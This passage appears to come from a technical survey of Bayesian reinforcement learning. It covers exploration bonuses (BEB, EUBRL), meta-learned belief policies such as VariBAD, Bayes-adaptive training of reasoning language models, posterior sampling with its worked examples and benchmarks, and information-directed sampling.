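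Search suits an agent that has few actions, can simulate a sampled model quickly and has time to compute before each decision. It also works well with structured priors, because it samples from the posterior only at the start of each simulation. Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026) write in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* that tree search fails to scale to high-dimensional tasks.

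### Planning in the mean model with a bonus

An agent with thousands of decisions to make may not be able to afford a search before each one. Planning with the mean model is much cheaper, but that agent never tries the new option in the two-option problem. Kolter and Ng keep the mean model and add a bonus to the reward. Their Bayesian exploration bonus, or BEB, solves

$$\tilde V_n(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \frac{\beta}{1+\alpha_0(s,a)} + \sum_{s'} \bar P(s' \mid s,b,a)\, \tilde V_{n-1}(s') \Big],$$

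where $\alpha_0(s,a)$ is the sum of the Dirichlet parameters for that state and action, and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. The belief $b$ stays fixed during planning, so this is an ordinary MDP with S states. With 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, solving it takes about 800,000 multiplications. The agent acts, updates its counts, and solves the problem again.

In the two-option problem, the new option starts with $\alpha_0 = 2$ and an average reward of 0.5. With the bonus, its score is 0.5 + β/3, so the agent tries it if β is above 0.3. After one reward and one failure, its score is 0.5 + β/5, and the agent returns to the known option if β is below 0.5. Any β between 0.3 and 0.5 reproduces the Bayes-optimal plan for four choices.

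The right value of β depends on the horizon, however. With three choices, the best plan never tries the new option, so β has to be below 0.3. With ten, the best plan tries it again after one reward and one failure but gives up if the first try fails, which requires a β between 0.5 and 1.07. The Bayes-optimal agent accounts for the time remaining, but here the designer has to do so when choosing β.

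### What the bonus guarantees

Kolter and Ng prove a guarantee for β = 2H², where H is the number of steps the agent plans ahead and each reward lies between 0 and 1. The proof uses the fact that one more observation changes the average next-state probabilities for an action by at most 2/(1 + $\alpha_0$) in total. In H steps the belief can change at most H times, and values are at most H, which roughly accounts for 2H². A bonus of this size is at least as large as anything the agent could gain by updating its belief, so the values it plans with are never below the Bayes-optimal ones. The excess shrinks as the counts grow.

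With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent then comes within ε of the Bayes-optimal value on all but

$$O\!\left(\frac{S A H^6}{\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{SA}{\delta}\right)$$

steps. For Strens's Chain problem, with five states, two actions, H = 6 and ε = 0.1, the fraction alone is about 47 million. The guarantee shows how the difficulty grows with the size of the problem, but it does not help much in choosing settings.

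The value of β that the proof requires is also far too large in practice. An agent that plans four steps ahead would use β = 32. If the new option gives a reward only 20% of the time, that agent takes it about 80 times before going back to the known option. On the Chain, the proof requires β = 72, but the best value Kolter and Ng found was 2.5.

With that setting, BEB collected more reward than MBIE-EB, a similar method whose bonus shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has tried the action. After 100 tries, BEB's bonus is about a hundredth of β and MBIE-EB's is a tenth. But Ma and Lee report average totals on the Chain of 3,430 for BEB and 3,462 for MBIE-EB, so this problem does not settle which bonus shrinks at the better rate.

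When the bonus shrinks faster, an unlucky run of results can more easily make the agent abandon a good option permanently. The average of n results is typically off by an amount proportional to 1/√n, so a bonus that shrinks faster than this eventually becomes too small to make up for the error. Kolter and Ng prove that for any such bonus, there is a problem in which the agent gives up on the better option with probability at least 0.15. An agent that closely imitates the Bayes-optimal one has to accept some of this risk.

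### What the bonus leaves out

BEB's bonus depends only on a count, so an action receives it even if no result could change a later choice, as with the television that shows random pictures. The agent keeps taking such actions until the bonus has worn off.

The count also leaves out what the agent can infer about unvisited states from its prior and the states it has visited. In the infinite grid, an agent that has found many empty cells in a column has learned something about the rest of that column, but its count for an unvisited cell is still zero. Guez and colleagues note that detailed prior knowledge is hard to express as a bonus.

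The mean model itself can mislead. Suppose one of two buttons always opens a door and the other never does, and the agent thinks each is equally likely to be the right one. In the mean model, each button opens the door half the time, so pressing the left one twice appears to work with probability 3/4. The true probability is 1/2, because the second press repeats the result of the first. The agent considers this mean model impossible. Lin and colleagues make the same point about beliefs with several peaks. The average of such a belief often falls in the improbable region between the peaks, and they say that planning with it leads to poor policies. They study offline learning, where the agent has a fixed set of data and cannot collect more.

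### EUBRL

An added bonus has another weakness, according to Ma and Lee. When an agent has hardly tried an action, its estimate of the reward is unreliable, and adding a bonus leaves that estimate at full weight. Their method, EUBRL, moves weight between the two:

$$r_{\text{EUBRL}}(s,a) = (1-u)\,\bar r(s,a) + u\,E(s,a), \qquad u = \frac{E(s,a)}{E_{\max}}.$$

Here $\bar r$ is the estimated reward, $E$ measures how uncertain the agent is about the action's next states and rewards, and $E_{\max}$ is the largest possible uncertainty, which usually comes from the prior. The factor η scales $E$. When the agent knows nothing about an action, $u$ = 1 and the estimate has no effect. As data accumulate, $u$ falls towards 0 and the weight shifts to the estimate.

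Suppose $E_{\max}$ = 2 and a lucky first try gives an estimated reward of 0.8. If the uncertainty is still 1.5, the agent plans with a reward of 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.33. Adding the uncertainty as a bonus would give 2.3. Once the uncertainty has fallen to 0.2, the agent plans with 0.74, slightly below the estimate. In general, EUBRL raises the reward only while the uncertainty is larger than the estimated reward.

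Ma and Lee study problems with discounting and no episodes. They measure regret by adding up, over the states the agent visits, the difference between the best value and the value of the agent's current policy. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this regret is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{SAT}}{(1-\gamma)^{1.5}} + \frac{S^2A}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

up to a constant. The second term does not grow with T, and for long runs the first matches the lowest regret that any method can guarantee. The result also covers Bayesian agents with a Dirichlet prior on transitions and a normal prior on rewards whose noise level is known.

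They compared the methods on the Chain and on Loop, a deterministic problem with two loops, one of which gives a larger reward. Each figure in the table is an average over 500 runs of 1,000 steps. R-MAX is an optimistic method that assigns the highest possible reward to any action it has not tried often enough.

| Method | Chain | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Mean model, no bonus | 3,078 | 233 |
| R-MAX | 3,090 | 394 |
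| BEB | 3,430 | 386 |
| EUBRL | 3,473 | 395 |

Most of the improvement comes from having a bonus at all. EUBRL beat BEB by about 1% on the Chain and 2% on Loop, but its advantage grew in larger problems with rare rewards. DeepSea is a square grid where the agent reaches the reward only by moving right at every step, and each move right carries a small penalty. Most methods solved the deterministic version. EUBRL with a prior that encouraged exploration solved the version with random transitions and rewards in every run.

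Methods in this family typically fail because the bonus is badly scaled. If it is too large, the agent keeps returning to poor actions long after its estimates of them have stopped changing, and its reward stays low. If it is too small, some actions remain almost untried, and runs with different random seeds settle on different policies. Guez and colleagues found that BEB needed a different β in each of their test problems, so a value that worked in one problem is only weak evidence that it will work in another. A strong prior can have the same effect as a small β, because the prior's imaginary observations also shrink the bonus.

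Bonuses work well in problems with a moderate number of states, simple counts and a long run of decisions, which gives the agent time to recover from some wasted exploration. They work less well in short problems, where the best amount of exploration depends closely on how many steps remain.

### Training a policy on many models in advance

Search and bonuses both require planning while the agent is acting. A policy can instead be trained beforehand. The training program draws a model from the prior, lets the policy act in it for a fixed number of steps, and adjusts the policy to earn more reward. Then it draws another model and repeats. The policy remembers what it has seen, and the program clears this memory only when it changes the model.

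In the two-option problem, the program would draw θ, let the policy make four choices, and clear the policy's memory. The Bayes-optimal plan maximises the average reward over many such rounds, so the highest possible average is that plan's value, 2.433. A policy that achieves this average must behave like the Bayes-optimal agent. Nobody has to write down a prior or apply Bayes' rule, because the program that draws the models takes the place of the prior and the policy's memory comes to act as a belief.

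This approach belongs to meta-learning, or learning how to learn. Hoppmann and Scholz call RL², from 2016, the first landmark among memory-based methods. In RL², a recurrent neural network processes the history, updating an internal state at each step, and chooses the actions. It has to learn from rewards alone both what the history implies about the environment and how to act on that information.

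Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues (2019), in *VariBAD*, separated these two jobs. Their agent has three parts:

- An encoder, a recurrent network, reads the history and outputs a mean and a spread for a short list of numbers, $m$, that describes the current environment.
- A decoder predicts next states and rewards, given $m$.
- A policy chooses actions from the current state together with the mean and spread of $m$.

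The mean and spread serve as the belief. For the history $h_t$ up to step t, training makes this quantity as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_{m \sim q(m \mid h_t)}\big[\log p(\text{all states and rewards} \mid m)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(m \mid h_t)\,\|\,q(m \mid h_{t-1})\big).$$

Here $q$ is the encoder's distribution over $m$. The first term is high when the decoder predicts the whole recorded run well, including the steps after $t$, so the encoder learns to infer what the agent has not yet seen. The second term, the KL divergence, measures how much the new belief differs from the previous one, so the belief should change only when that improves the predictions. Zintgraf and colleagues train the policy separately by reinforcement learning. During use, the agent runs only the encoder and the policy, without planning or further training.

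### How close trained policies come to the Bayes-optimal one

The most direct evidence comes from a grid small enough for Zintgraf and colleagues to work out the Bayes-optimal behaviour. The agent starts in a corner and looks for a goal hidden in a marked area. It has six episodes of 15 steps, and the goal stays in the same place across episodes. The Bayes-optimal agent searches the possible cells without revisiting any, and from the second episode on it does as well as an agent that knew the goal from the start. The trained agent reaches that level in the third episode, averaged over 20 training runs. Posterior sampling, which walks straight to one guessed cell after another, needs all six episodes to reach it.

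Results on one small grid cannot show that such agents stay close to the optimum in general. Zintgraf and colleagues also report higher rewards during learning than earlier methods on simulated robots, but nobody can compute the Bayes-optimal reward in those tasks, so how far the agents fall short of it is unknown.

de Vries, He and colleagues (2026), in *VariBASed*, add planning to the training. At each decision, the program follows a set of imagined histories, called particles, for a few steps through the learned model, updating the belief along each one. It gives more weight to particles with higher rewards and trains the policy to imitate the actions that come out best. It also reweights the particles to correct for errors in the learned belief. The planning takes extra time, but it gives the policy better examples, and learning from long histories is usually the more expensive part of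 training.

More planning helped in one test but not in the other. In a grid with an unknown goal, de Vries and colleagues compared planning one step ahead with 8 particles, two steps ahead with 16, and four steps ahead with 32, using 30 training runs for each. Agents with larger planning budgets learned clearly better policies. In a task where the agent searches for the best value of an unknown function, going from 8 to 32 particles made the results slightly worse. They explain that using few particles adds noise, which leads the agent to collect more varied data. The comparison with RL² is less informative because their version did not learn at all, which they say may be due to poor tuning.

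### Language models that can change their minds

*Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies Bayes-adaptive reasoning to language models that reason in steps before answering. Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning, with a reward for a correct final answer, and some trained models go back and correct earlier steps. Zhang and colleagues argue that ordinary training doesn't explain why this should help, since a policy that memorises the answers to the training problems is already optimal. They used GRPO to train a model limited to responses of 32 tokens (short pieces of text). It learned to answer without reasoning and matched the training accuracy of a model allowed 1,024 tokens, but it did worse on new problems.

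Their main theoretical result compares Markovian policies, which use only the current state, with policies that also use the history. Suppose a tree has four end points and the reward is equally likely to be at any of them. The optimal policy for a known MDP can be deterministic and Markovian, and such a policy always goes to the same end point, so its expected reward is 1/4. A policy that uses the history can go back and try another end point until it finds the reward, so its expected reward is 1. The number of end points doubles with each extra level of the tree, so the ratio between the two expected rewards grows exponentially with the length of the direct path to the reward.

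The proof doesn't penalize extra steps, although with 1,024 end points the policy with a memory visits about 500 of them on average before it succeeds. The gap also depends on the Markovian policy being deterministic, because one that moved through the tree at random, including backwards, would eventually reach the reward too. The agent must also see whether each end point gives a reward. A language model answering a new question gets no such signal, so it has to judge its own attempts.

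Zhang and colleagues' method, BARL, treats each candidate answer as a hypothesis about the environment. For each training problem, it samples five answers from the language model and adds the correct one. It then values each reasoning step as a weighted average over these hypotheses. A hypothesis gets more weight if the model currently assigns its answer a high probability and if the hypothesis has predicted the rewards so far. When rewards contradict a favoured hypothesis, its weight falls, which encourages the model to try something else.

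In a small test, the agent had to repeat a given token three times in a row within 29 steps, the length of the shortest sequence containing all 27 possible triplets of three tokens. The training problems used tokens 0 and 1, and the test used token 2. An agent trained the ordinary way memorised the two training answers and did poorly on the test. The BARL agent learned to try a new triplet when the last one failed, and did well. It learned faster when its list of hypotheses contained only the three triplets that repeat one token. The test token was new, but its triplet was on both the full and the shortened list from the start, so the test problem was within the agent's prior.

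For mathematics, the table shows average accuracy in percent over four problem sets. "Progress" is ordinary training that also rewards each step that makes the correct answer more probable.

| Model | GRPO | Progress | BARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 58.4 | 59.6 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 63.5 | 64.5 | 65.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.9 | 58.7 | 59.3 |

The gains were between 0.4 and 1.9 points, far from exponential, but BARL also used up to 50% fewer tokens than GRPO and up to 39% fewer than Progress. Revising more often did not make a model more accurate. The untrained 1.5B model showed more signs of reflection than the BARL version but solved fewer problems.

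### When the real problem was not in the training

A trained policy suits a designer who can simulate many environments like the real one and needs quick decisions afterwards. Its failures typically come from problems outside the training distribution. If the policy for the two-option problem trained only on values of θ below 0.5, the best it could learn is never to try the new option, and it would still never try it if the real θ were 0.9. In the grid, a policy trained with goals inside the marked area has not learned to search anywhere else. Zintgraf et al. and de Vries et al. tested their agents on problems from the training distribution, so their results do not show what happens outside it.

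An agent that updates a Dirichlet prior by counting will eventually correct a wrong belief about an action if it keeps taking that action, because the data outweigh the prior. A trained encoder may not, because it has learned from only the kinds of history that came up in training. Two warning signs are that its predictions keep failing while the spread of its belief stays small, and that the reward does not rise from one episode to the next. VariBAD does not use its decoder after training, so detecting the first sign requires keeping the decoder running and comparing its predictions with what happens. Training on a wider range of models makes the failure less likely, but the agent then has more possibilities to rule out in every problem and takes longer to start collecting reward.

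## Posterior sampling step by step

Tree search, bonuses and training in advance are all ways to approximate the Bayes-optimal plan. In posterior sampling, the agent instead draws one model at random from its current belief and acts for a while as if that model were true. Strens called this method "Bayesian dynamic programming". Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, renamed it posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL), because it is neither Bayes-optimal nor a direct approximation of the Bayes-optimal plan.

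### The algorithm

In a problem with episodes, the agent does the following in each episode $k$:

1. Draw one model $M_k$ from the posterior.
2. Work backwards through the Bellman equation to find the best policy $\pi_k$ for $M_k$.
3. Follow $\pi_k$ for all H steps of the episode, whatever happens.
4. Update the posterior with the observed transitions and rewards.

With a Dirichlet belief, step 1 is quick. For each state and action, the agent draws an independent gamma-distributed number for every next state, using that state's Dirichlet parameter as the shape, and divides each number by the sum of them all.

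The machine's operator is unsure only about the probability $p$ that a service works and starts from a Beta(1, 1) prior. Suppose the first draw is $p$ = 0.8. In that model, servicing a worn machine with two days left is worth 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88, and running it is worth 0.8. The plan for the episode is therefore to run a good machine, service a worn one if two days are left, and run it in any condition on the last day. If the machine wears out on the first day, the operator services it and adds one to the count of successful or failed services. If it does not, the episode gives no information about $p$, and the operator draws again from the same belief after the three days. With a draw of 0.5, the operator would have planned never to service the machine.

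The greedy operator who saw one service fail estimated $p$ as 0 and never tried again. With posterior sampling, the belief after one failure is Beta(1, 2), and a draw from it exceeds 2/3 with probability (1/3)² = 1/9. The operator therefore still plans a service in one episode out of nine and can keep learning about $p$.

### Why each policy comes up as often as it should

The posterior is the distribution of the true model $M^*$ given the data, and the agent draws $M_k$ from that same distribution. Anything computed from the model therefore has the same distribution in both cases. Let $f(M)$ be the best policy for model $M$, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. Then, for any policy $\pi$,

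$$P(\pi_k = \pi \mid \text{data}) = P(f(M_k) = \pi \mid \text{data}) = P(f(M^*) = \pi \mid \text{data}).$$

The agent follows each policy with the probability it assigns to that policy being the best. Before any service, the operator thinks there is a 1/3 chance that $p$ exceeds 2/3, so 1/3 of the draws lead to a plan that includes servicing.

The agent never has to calculate these probabilities. With 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, there are 4²⁰⁰⁰ deterministic policies, too many to list. The agent draws one MDP from the posterior and solves it, which selects each policy with the probability that it is the best.

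Each episode also takes little computation. In an environment with 6 states, 2 actions and 20 steps, solving the drawn model takes about 6 × 2 × 6 × 20 = 1,440 multiplications. The BAMDP for an environment of that size has far too many hyperstates to solve exactly. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* notes that drawing from the exact posterior may be hard with a general prior. Osband and colleagues suggest Markov chain Monte Carlo in that case, and the agent needs only one sample per episode.

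Posterior sampling saves computation because the agent treats the drawn model as known when solving it, so the plan contains no step whose purpose is to learn. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) makes the same point about bandit problems, noting that the agent has the whole posterior available but acts greedily on a single draw. All the exploration comes from differences between successive draws. While the agent is unsure, the draws differ a lot and lead to different policies. As data accumulate, the draws become alike and the agent explores less, without anyone having to set a bonus or a rate of random actions.

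### Four choices with posterior sampling

In the two-option problem, an episode is a single choice, so the agent draws a new θ before each choice. It takes the new option if the draw exceeds 0.6 and the known option otherwise. Under Beta(1, 1), it therefore takes the new option with probability 0.4 on the first choice. The table shows how that probability changes with the results, along with the agent's expected reward from a single choice under each belief.

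| Belief | Chance of taking the new option | Average reward of the new option | Expected reward from this choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.560 |
| Beta(2, 1) | 0.640 | 0.667 | 0.643 |
| Beta(1, 2) | 0.160 | 0.333 | 0.557 |
| Beta(3, 1) | 0.784 | 0.750 | 0.718 |
| Beta(2, 2) | 0.352 | 0.500 | 0.565 |
| Beta(1, 3) | 0.064 | 0.250 | 0.578 |

The first row, for example, comes from 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.6. To value a longer run, we can work backwards as before, except that a random draw now picks the option instead of a maximum. Let $W_n(b)$ be the expected total with $n$ choices left under belief $b$, let $q(b)$ be the chance of taking the new option and $m(b)$ its average reward, and let $b^+$ and $b^-$ be the beliefs after a reward and a failure. Then

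$$W_n(b) = q(b)\big[m(b)\,(1 + W_{n-1}(b^+)) + (1-m(b))\,W_{n-1}(b^-)\big] + (1-q(b))\big[0.6 + W_{n-1}(b)\big].$$

With three choices left, this gives 1.970 under Beta(2, 1), 1.680 under Beta(1, 2) and 1.725 under Beta(1, 1). At the start of a run of four, the total is therefore

$$0.4 \times \big[\tfrac12 \times 2.970 + \tfrac12 \times 1.680\big] + 0.6 \times \big[0.6 + 1.725\big] = 2.325.$$

That is less than the 2.433 of the Bayes-optimal plan, and it is also less than the 2.4 of the greedy agent.

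Posterior sampling does badly here because it doesn't account for how many choices remain. The probability of trying the new option is 0.4 whether the agent has one choice left or a thousand. With one choice left, a draw above 0.6 leads the agent to try the new option, which lowers its expected reward by 0.1. In longer runs, what the agent learns from trying it can make up for this loss.

| Number of choices | Posterior sampling | Greedy | Bayes-optimal |
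|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2.33 | 2.40 | 2.43 |
| 6 | 3.55 | 3.60 | 3.74 |
| 10 | 6.06 | 6.00 | 6.37 |

Posterior sampling earns an average of 0.56 on its first choice, 0.60 on its fourth and about 0.63 on its tenth, while the greedy agent averages 0.6 on every choice. The sampling agent's total reward therefore falls behind at first, but it catches up a little with each choice from the fifth on and moves ahead at the ninth. In the long run, its average reward per choice approaches 0.68, the average for an agent that knew θ.

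After a first failure, the Bayes-optimal agent with ten choices never returns to the new option, but the posterior-sampling agent returns with probability 0.16 at each later choice. Returning wastes choices if θ is low, but if θ is 0.9 the agent can find out that the option is good.

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) illustrates the same weakness with a gambler who plays a slot machine with many arms while waiting for friends. If the friends will probably arrive before the gambler could try every arm, the gambler should stay with the best of the first few. The tutorial mentions a variant called satisficing Thompson sampling, which looks for an action that is good enough instead of the best one.

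### How long to keep a draw

In a bandit problem, the agent can draw a new model from its posterior before every action, but doing this in an MDP can work very badly. The tutorial illustrates this with a corridor in which the agent starts in the middle, N steps from either end, and has N steps per episode. One end holds a reward. The agent knows everything except which end it is, and thinks both are equally likely.

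If the agent draws once per episode, it might draw "left" and walk left for all N steps. On arrival it either finds the reward or learns that the reward is at the other end, so one episode is enough to locate it.

If the agent draws a new model at every step, its belief doesn't change until it reaches an end, so each step's direction is an independent coin toss. It reaches the rewarding end only if all N tosses give the right direction, which has probability 2⁻ᴺ, or about one in a million episodes for N = 20. The agent always has the correct belief, but it keeps abandoning its plans. The gap is smaller with a vaguer prior. In the tutorial's simulation with a uniform Dirichlet prior on transitions, drawing at every step still did worse than drawing once per episode, and the difference grew with the length of the corridor. Drawing once per episode also means solving one MDP per episode instead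 of one per step.

Deep exploration is exploration that requires a plan of several steps. Strens already had the idea that keeping the same hypothesis for several steps makes exploration consistent, much as a person acts on one hunch long enough to test it before forming another.

Later accounts differ on how often Strens's agent drew a new model. Asmuth, Li and colleagues (2009), in *A Bayesian Sampling Approach to Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, say it drew one at a fixed interval, about as long as the agent needs to plan ahead. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues say it drew one at the end of an episode or after a fixed number of steps. Some experimenters have used a version that draws a new model at every step. Osband and Van Roy (2017), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, call this version a faulty benchmark.

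In Strens's original paper, the agent draws a new model at the start of each trial if trials have a finite length. Otherwise it draws after a fixed number of steps, related to how far ahead it needs to plan. In the experiments, it drew whenever it entered the starting state. In the Maze, it might never get back to the start, so it also drew every 24 steps. It draws before every action only in a bandit example, where a trial is one action long.

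Strens's agent initially collected more reward on the Chain, but less on the Maze, than an agent that solved its best-estimate model and sometimes took the least-tried action. Over the first 1,000 steps of the Chain, Strens's agent collected 3,158, against 2,855 for the other agent. Over the first 20,000 steps of the Maze, it collected only 750, against 1,508. By the eighth block of 20,000 steps, the two were about equal, at 1,864 and 1,856. The Maze had 264 states to learn about, so the models Strens's agent sampled early on were mostly wrong, and it acted on them for many trials.

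### Problems without resets

Without episodes, the designer must choose when the agent draws a new model from the posterior. Asmuth and colleagues describe a trade-off in which an agent that draws too often "thrashes" between plans and makes little progress, while one that draws too rarely keeps following an old model after the data have ruled it out.

Osband and colleagues take their rule for when to draw again from UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm they also compare against. The agent draws again when the number of visits to any state-action pair has doubled since the last draw. A pair with 4 visits at the last draw triggers a new one at 8, and a pair with 1,000 triggers one at 2,000. The agent therefore draws often while a few observations can change its belief, and rarely after that.

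Others have tried simpler schedules. *Posterior Sampling for Large Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2017) makes each stretch twice as long as the one before. In *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments* (2022), the agent draws a new model at each step with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.95, a draw lasts 20 steps on average. The table shows how much the rules differ over 10,000 steps in a problem with 6 states and 2 actions (12 state-action pairs).

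| Rule | Draws in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Every 20 steps | 500 |
| Coin toss with γ = 0.95 | about 500 |
| Any visit count doubles | fewer than 170 |
| Each stretch twice as long, starting from one step | 14 |

The rule based on visit counts adapts to what the agent has learned, but it needs a table entry for every state and action, which is impractical when there are very many states. The coin toss needs no table. The doubling schedule takes the least computation, but the agent keeps using an unlucky draw late in the run for thousands of steps. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (2016) points out that all these stretches between draws are artificial, since the environment follows the same rules throughout.

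### RiverSwim

Osband and colleagues compared PSRL with UCRL2, which keeps a range of plausible rewards and transition probabilities for each state and action and plans with the most favourable values in those ranges. Their main test was RiverSwim, a row of six states where a swimmer starts at the left end. Swimming left, with the current, always succeeds, but swimming right often fails. The left end gives a small reward and the right end a much larger one, so the best policy is to keep swimming right. An agent has to persist against the current to discover this.

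PSRL started with every Dirichlet parameter at 1/S and a vague prior on rewards. The researchers also tested both methods on random environments with ten states and five actions, drawn from the same kind of prior. The table gives the total regret over 10,000 steps, averaged over 20 simulations, both with a reset every 20 steps and without resets.

| | PSRL | UCRL2 |
|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim, resets | 68.8 | 1,260 |
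| RiverSwim, no resets | 106 | 3,640 |
| Random environments, resets | 10,400 | 59,200 |
| Random environments, no resets | 7,300 | 113,000 |

On RiverSwim, UCRL2's regret was about 18 times PSRL's with resets and 34 times without them. RiverSwim is not a typical draw from PSRL's prior, so PSRL's advantage does not depend on the prior matching the environment. But both environments are small, and UCRL2 uses very cautious ranges so that its guarantee holds in the worst case. A version of UCRL2 with tighter ranges did better, but its regret on RiverSwim was still far above PSRL's.

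### A chain of up to 100 states

Osband and Van Roy studied how learning time grows with problem size, using a chain of N states with episodes of N steps. The agent starts at the left end and can go left or right. Only the policy of going right at every step has a positive expected reward. A method that explores by taking random steps needs on the order of 2ᴺ episodes to learn this, or about 10¹⁵ for N = 50.

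Each algorithm ran for up to ten million episodes on chains of 2 to 100 states, with ten random seeds for each length. The learning time was the first episode by which the average regret per episode had dropped to 0.1. PSRL found the optimal policy with every seed at every length.

They also tested Gaussian PSRL, which plans with average estimates and adds normally distributed noise to the value of each action at each step. It also succeeded with every seed but took longer than PSRL. On the chains, the learning time grew roughly as N⁵ for UCRL2, N⁴ for Gaussian PSRL and N³ for PSRL, so doubling the chain's length multiplies the time by about 32, 16 and 8, respectively.

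Osband and Van Roy also tried shrinking the optimistic algorithms' ranges to as little as a hundredth of their original width. This sometimes helped but did not close the gap with PSRL. The learning time still grew at much the same rate, and with the tightest ranges some runs never learned. BEB, the bonus method of Kolter and Ng, also scaled worse than PSRL on these chains.

More draws did not help PSRL either. Asmuth and colleagues proposed drawing several models and letting the agent pick the most favourable one at each state. Osband and Van Roy tried a similar variant, which behaved almost exactly like PSRL with one draw but took more computation. On Strens's Chain, with separate beliefs for every state and action, Asmuth and colleagues report a score of 3,003 for their method with five draws, lower than the 3,158 that Strens reports for one.

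### Why separate bounds are too optimistic

Optimism and posterior sampling both favour actions that might be very good. Osband and Van Roy attribute the size of the gap between them to the way algorithms such as UCRL2 build a separate range for each state and action.

Suppose an action leads to one of 100 states with equal probability, and the agent's estimate of the reward in each state is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The action's value is the average of the 100 rewards. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the value has a standard deviation of 0.1/√100 = 0.01. An optimistic agent that raises each reward by one standard deviation gets a value of 0.6, which is ten of the value's standard deviations above 0.5. Each of the 100 guesses is plausible on its own, but it is practically impossible for all of them to be true together. A PSRL agent draws each reward separately.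 Some draws are too high and others too low, so the sampled value is usually within about 0.01 of 0.5.

The same thing happens over time. If each of 25 steps has an independent error with standard deviation 0.1, an optimistic agent adds these up to 2.5, but the standard deviation of the sum is only 0.5. In real episodes the total varies even less, because an agent that has already had one extremely bad transition has little value left to lose, so the worst case cannot happen at every step. Gaussian PSRL does not account for this because it adds separate noise at each step, which is why Osband and Van Roy expected it to fall between the two other methods.

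They tested this explanation on an environment with no decisions, in which one state leads to many others at random. After 1,000 episodes, UCRL2's optimistic value was far from the true value, and the error grew with the number of states, even when UCRL2 had the exact transition probabilities. PSRL's sampled values stayed close to the true value.

The effect appears in the tutorial's simulation of a recommendation service. The agent shows each user 100 of 1,000 items, and the user clicks on the first attractive one. A standard optimistic rule assumes that all 100 items are as attractive as the data allow. Over 20,000 rounds, its regret was about 1,223, against 72 for Thompson sampling. Tuning the optimistic rule for this problem reduced its regret to 115. In a smaller version, with 50 items and 10 shown, the tuned rule had lower regret than Thompson sampling, 160 against 183. This fits the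 explanation, because less excess optimism accumulates when fewer items are shown.

Osband and Van Roy also argue that an optimistic algorithm as efficient as PSRL would probably take too much computation, because it would have to search a set of models with a complicated shape. Later work has weakened this argument. *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* describes an optimistic algorithm, UCBVI, that matches the best possible worst-case regret rate by adding a bonus at each step of the backward calculation, without searching for a single optimistic model. The experiments are therefore evidence against one common form of optimism, but they don't show how PSRL compares with better forms.

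### Actions that only reveal

A PSRL agent follows only policies that are optimal for some model it considers possible, so it never takes an action that no such policy includes. This is sensible if the action is merely bad, but it is a serious defect if taking the action would reveal which policy is best.

Suppose an agent has nine options. One of the first eight pays 1 every time, the other seven never pay, and the agent considers each of the eight equally likely to be the one that pays. The ninth never pays but displays the number of the paying option. In Russo and Van Roy's *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (2014), the ninth option instead pays 1/(2θ), where θ is the number of the option that pays 1, so the payment reveals θ.

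An agent that samples from its posterior draws one of the eight models and takes the option that is best in that model. The ninth option is not the best in any model, so the agent never takes it. It tries the other options one by one until it finds the right one, failing 3.5 times on average and losing 1 each time. An agent that takes the ninth option once loses 1 and then always chooses correctly. With 1,000 options instead of eight, the average loss is 499.5 for posterior sampling and still 1 for the other agent. Optimism fails in the same way, because the ninth option never has the highest plausible value.

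The cause is step 2 of the algorithm. Within the drawn model, the agent already knows which option gives the reward, so it would learn nothing from the ninth. The machine's operator would face the same problem if a one-day workshop test could measure $p$, because the test wastes a day in any model where $p$ is known.

Russo and Van Roy give a less artificial case. A service recommends products to a customer of unknown type, and each product suits one type. The best display for a known type contains only products that suit it, so posterior sampling never mixes types in a display. With 100 types and ten places per display, it may need up to 100 displays to find the customer's type. A service that puts products for ten different types in each display needs about ten displays at most, because the customer's choice and review show whether one of the products fits.

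### Information-directed sampling

Russo and Van Roy's reply is to count information directly. Under information-directed sampling, the agent weighs what an action costs now against how much it reveals about which action is best. It measures what it does not yet know by the entropy of its belief about the best action. For eight equally likely options this is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and it is zero when the agent is certain. The information gain $g(a)$ of an action is the average reduction in entropy from seeing its result. The expected regret $\Delta(a)$ is the average reward that the agent gives up on this choice by taking $a$ instead of the best action. At every choice, the agent picks the probabilities $\pi$ over actions that minimise the information ratio,

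$$\Psi(\pi) = \frac{\Delta(\pi)^2}{g(\pi)},$$

where $\Delta(\pi)$ and $g(\pi)$ are averages over the actions under $\pi$. The ratio is a kind of price, the squared regret per bit.

In the example, trying one of the eight options succeeds with probability 1/8 and otherwise leaves seven, so the information gain is 3 − 7/8 × log₂ 7 = 0.54 bits.

| Action | Expected regret now | Information gain (bits) | Ratio |
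|---|---|---|---|
| One of the eight options | 0.875 | 0.54 | 1.41 |
| The ninth option | 1.000 | 3.00 | 0.33 |

The agent takes the ninth option, learns the answer and has no further regret. If there are only two ordinary options, the agent tries one of them instead, which also reveals everything and has an expected regret of 0.5 rather than 1. Under this rule, the agent uses the revealing option only when there are at least four ordinary ones, which is also when doing so lowers its total regret.

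The two-option problem shows why the rule chooses probabilities instead of a single action. Taking the known option has an expected regret of 0.08 and gives no information. Taking the new one has an expected regret of 0.18 and gives 0.18 bits. If the agent takes the new option with probability $q$, the ratio is

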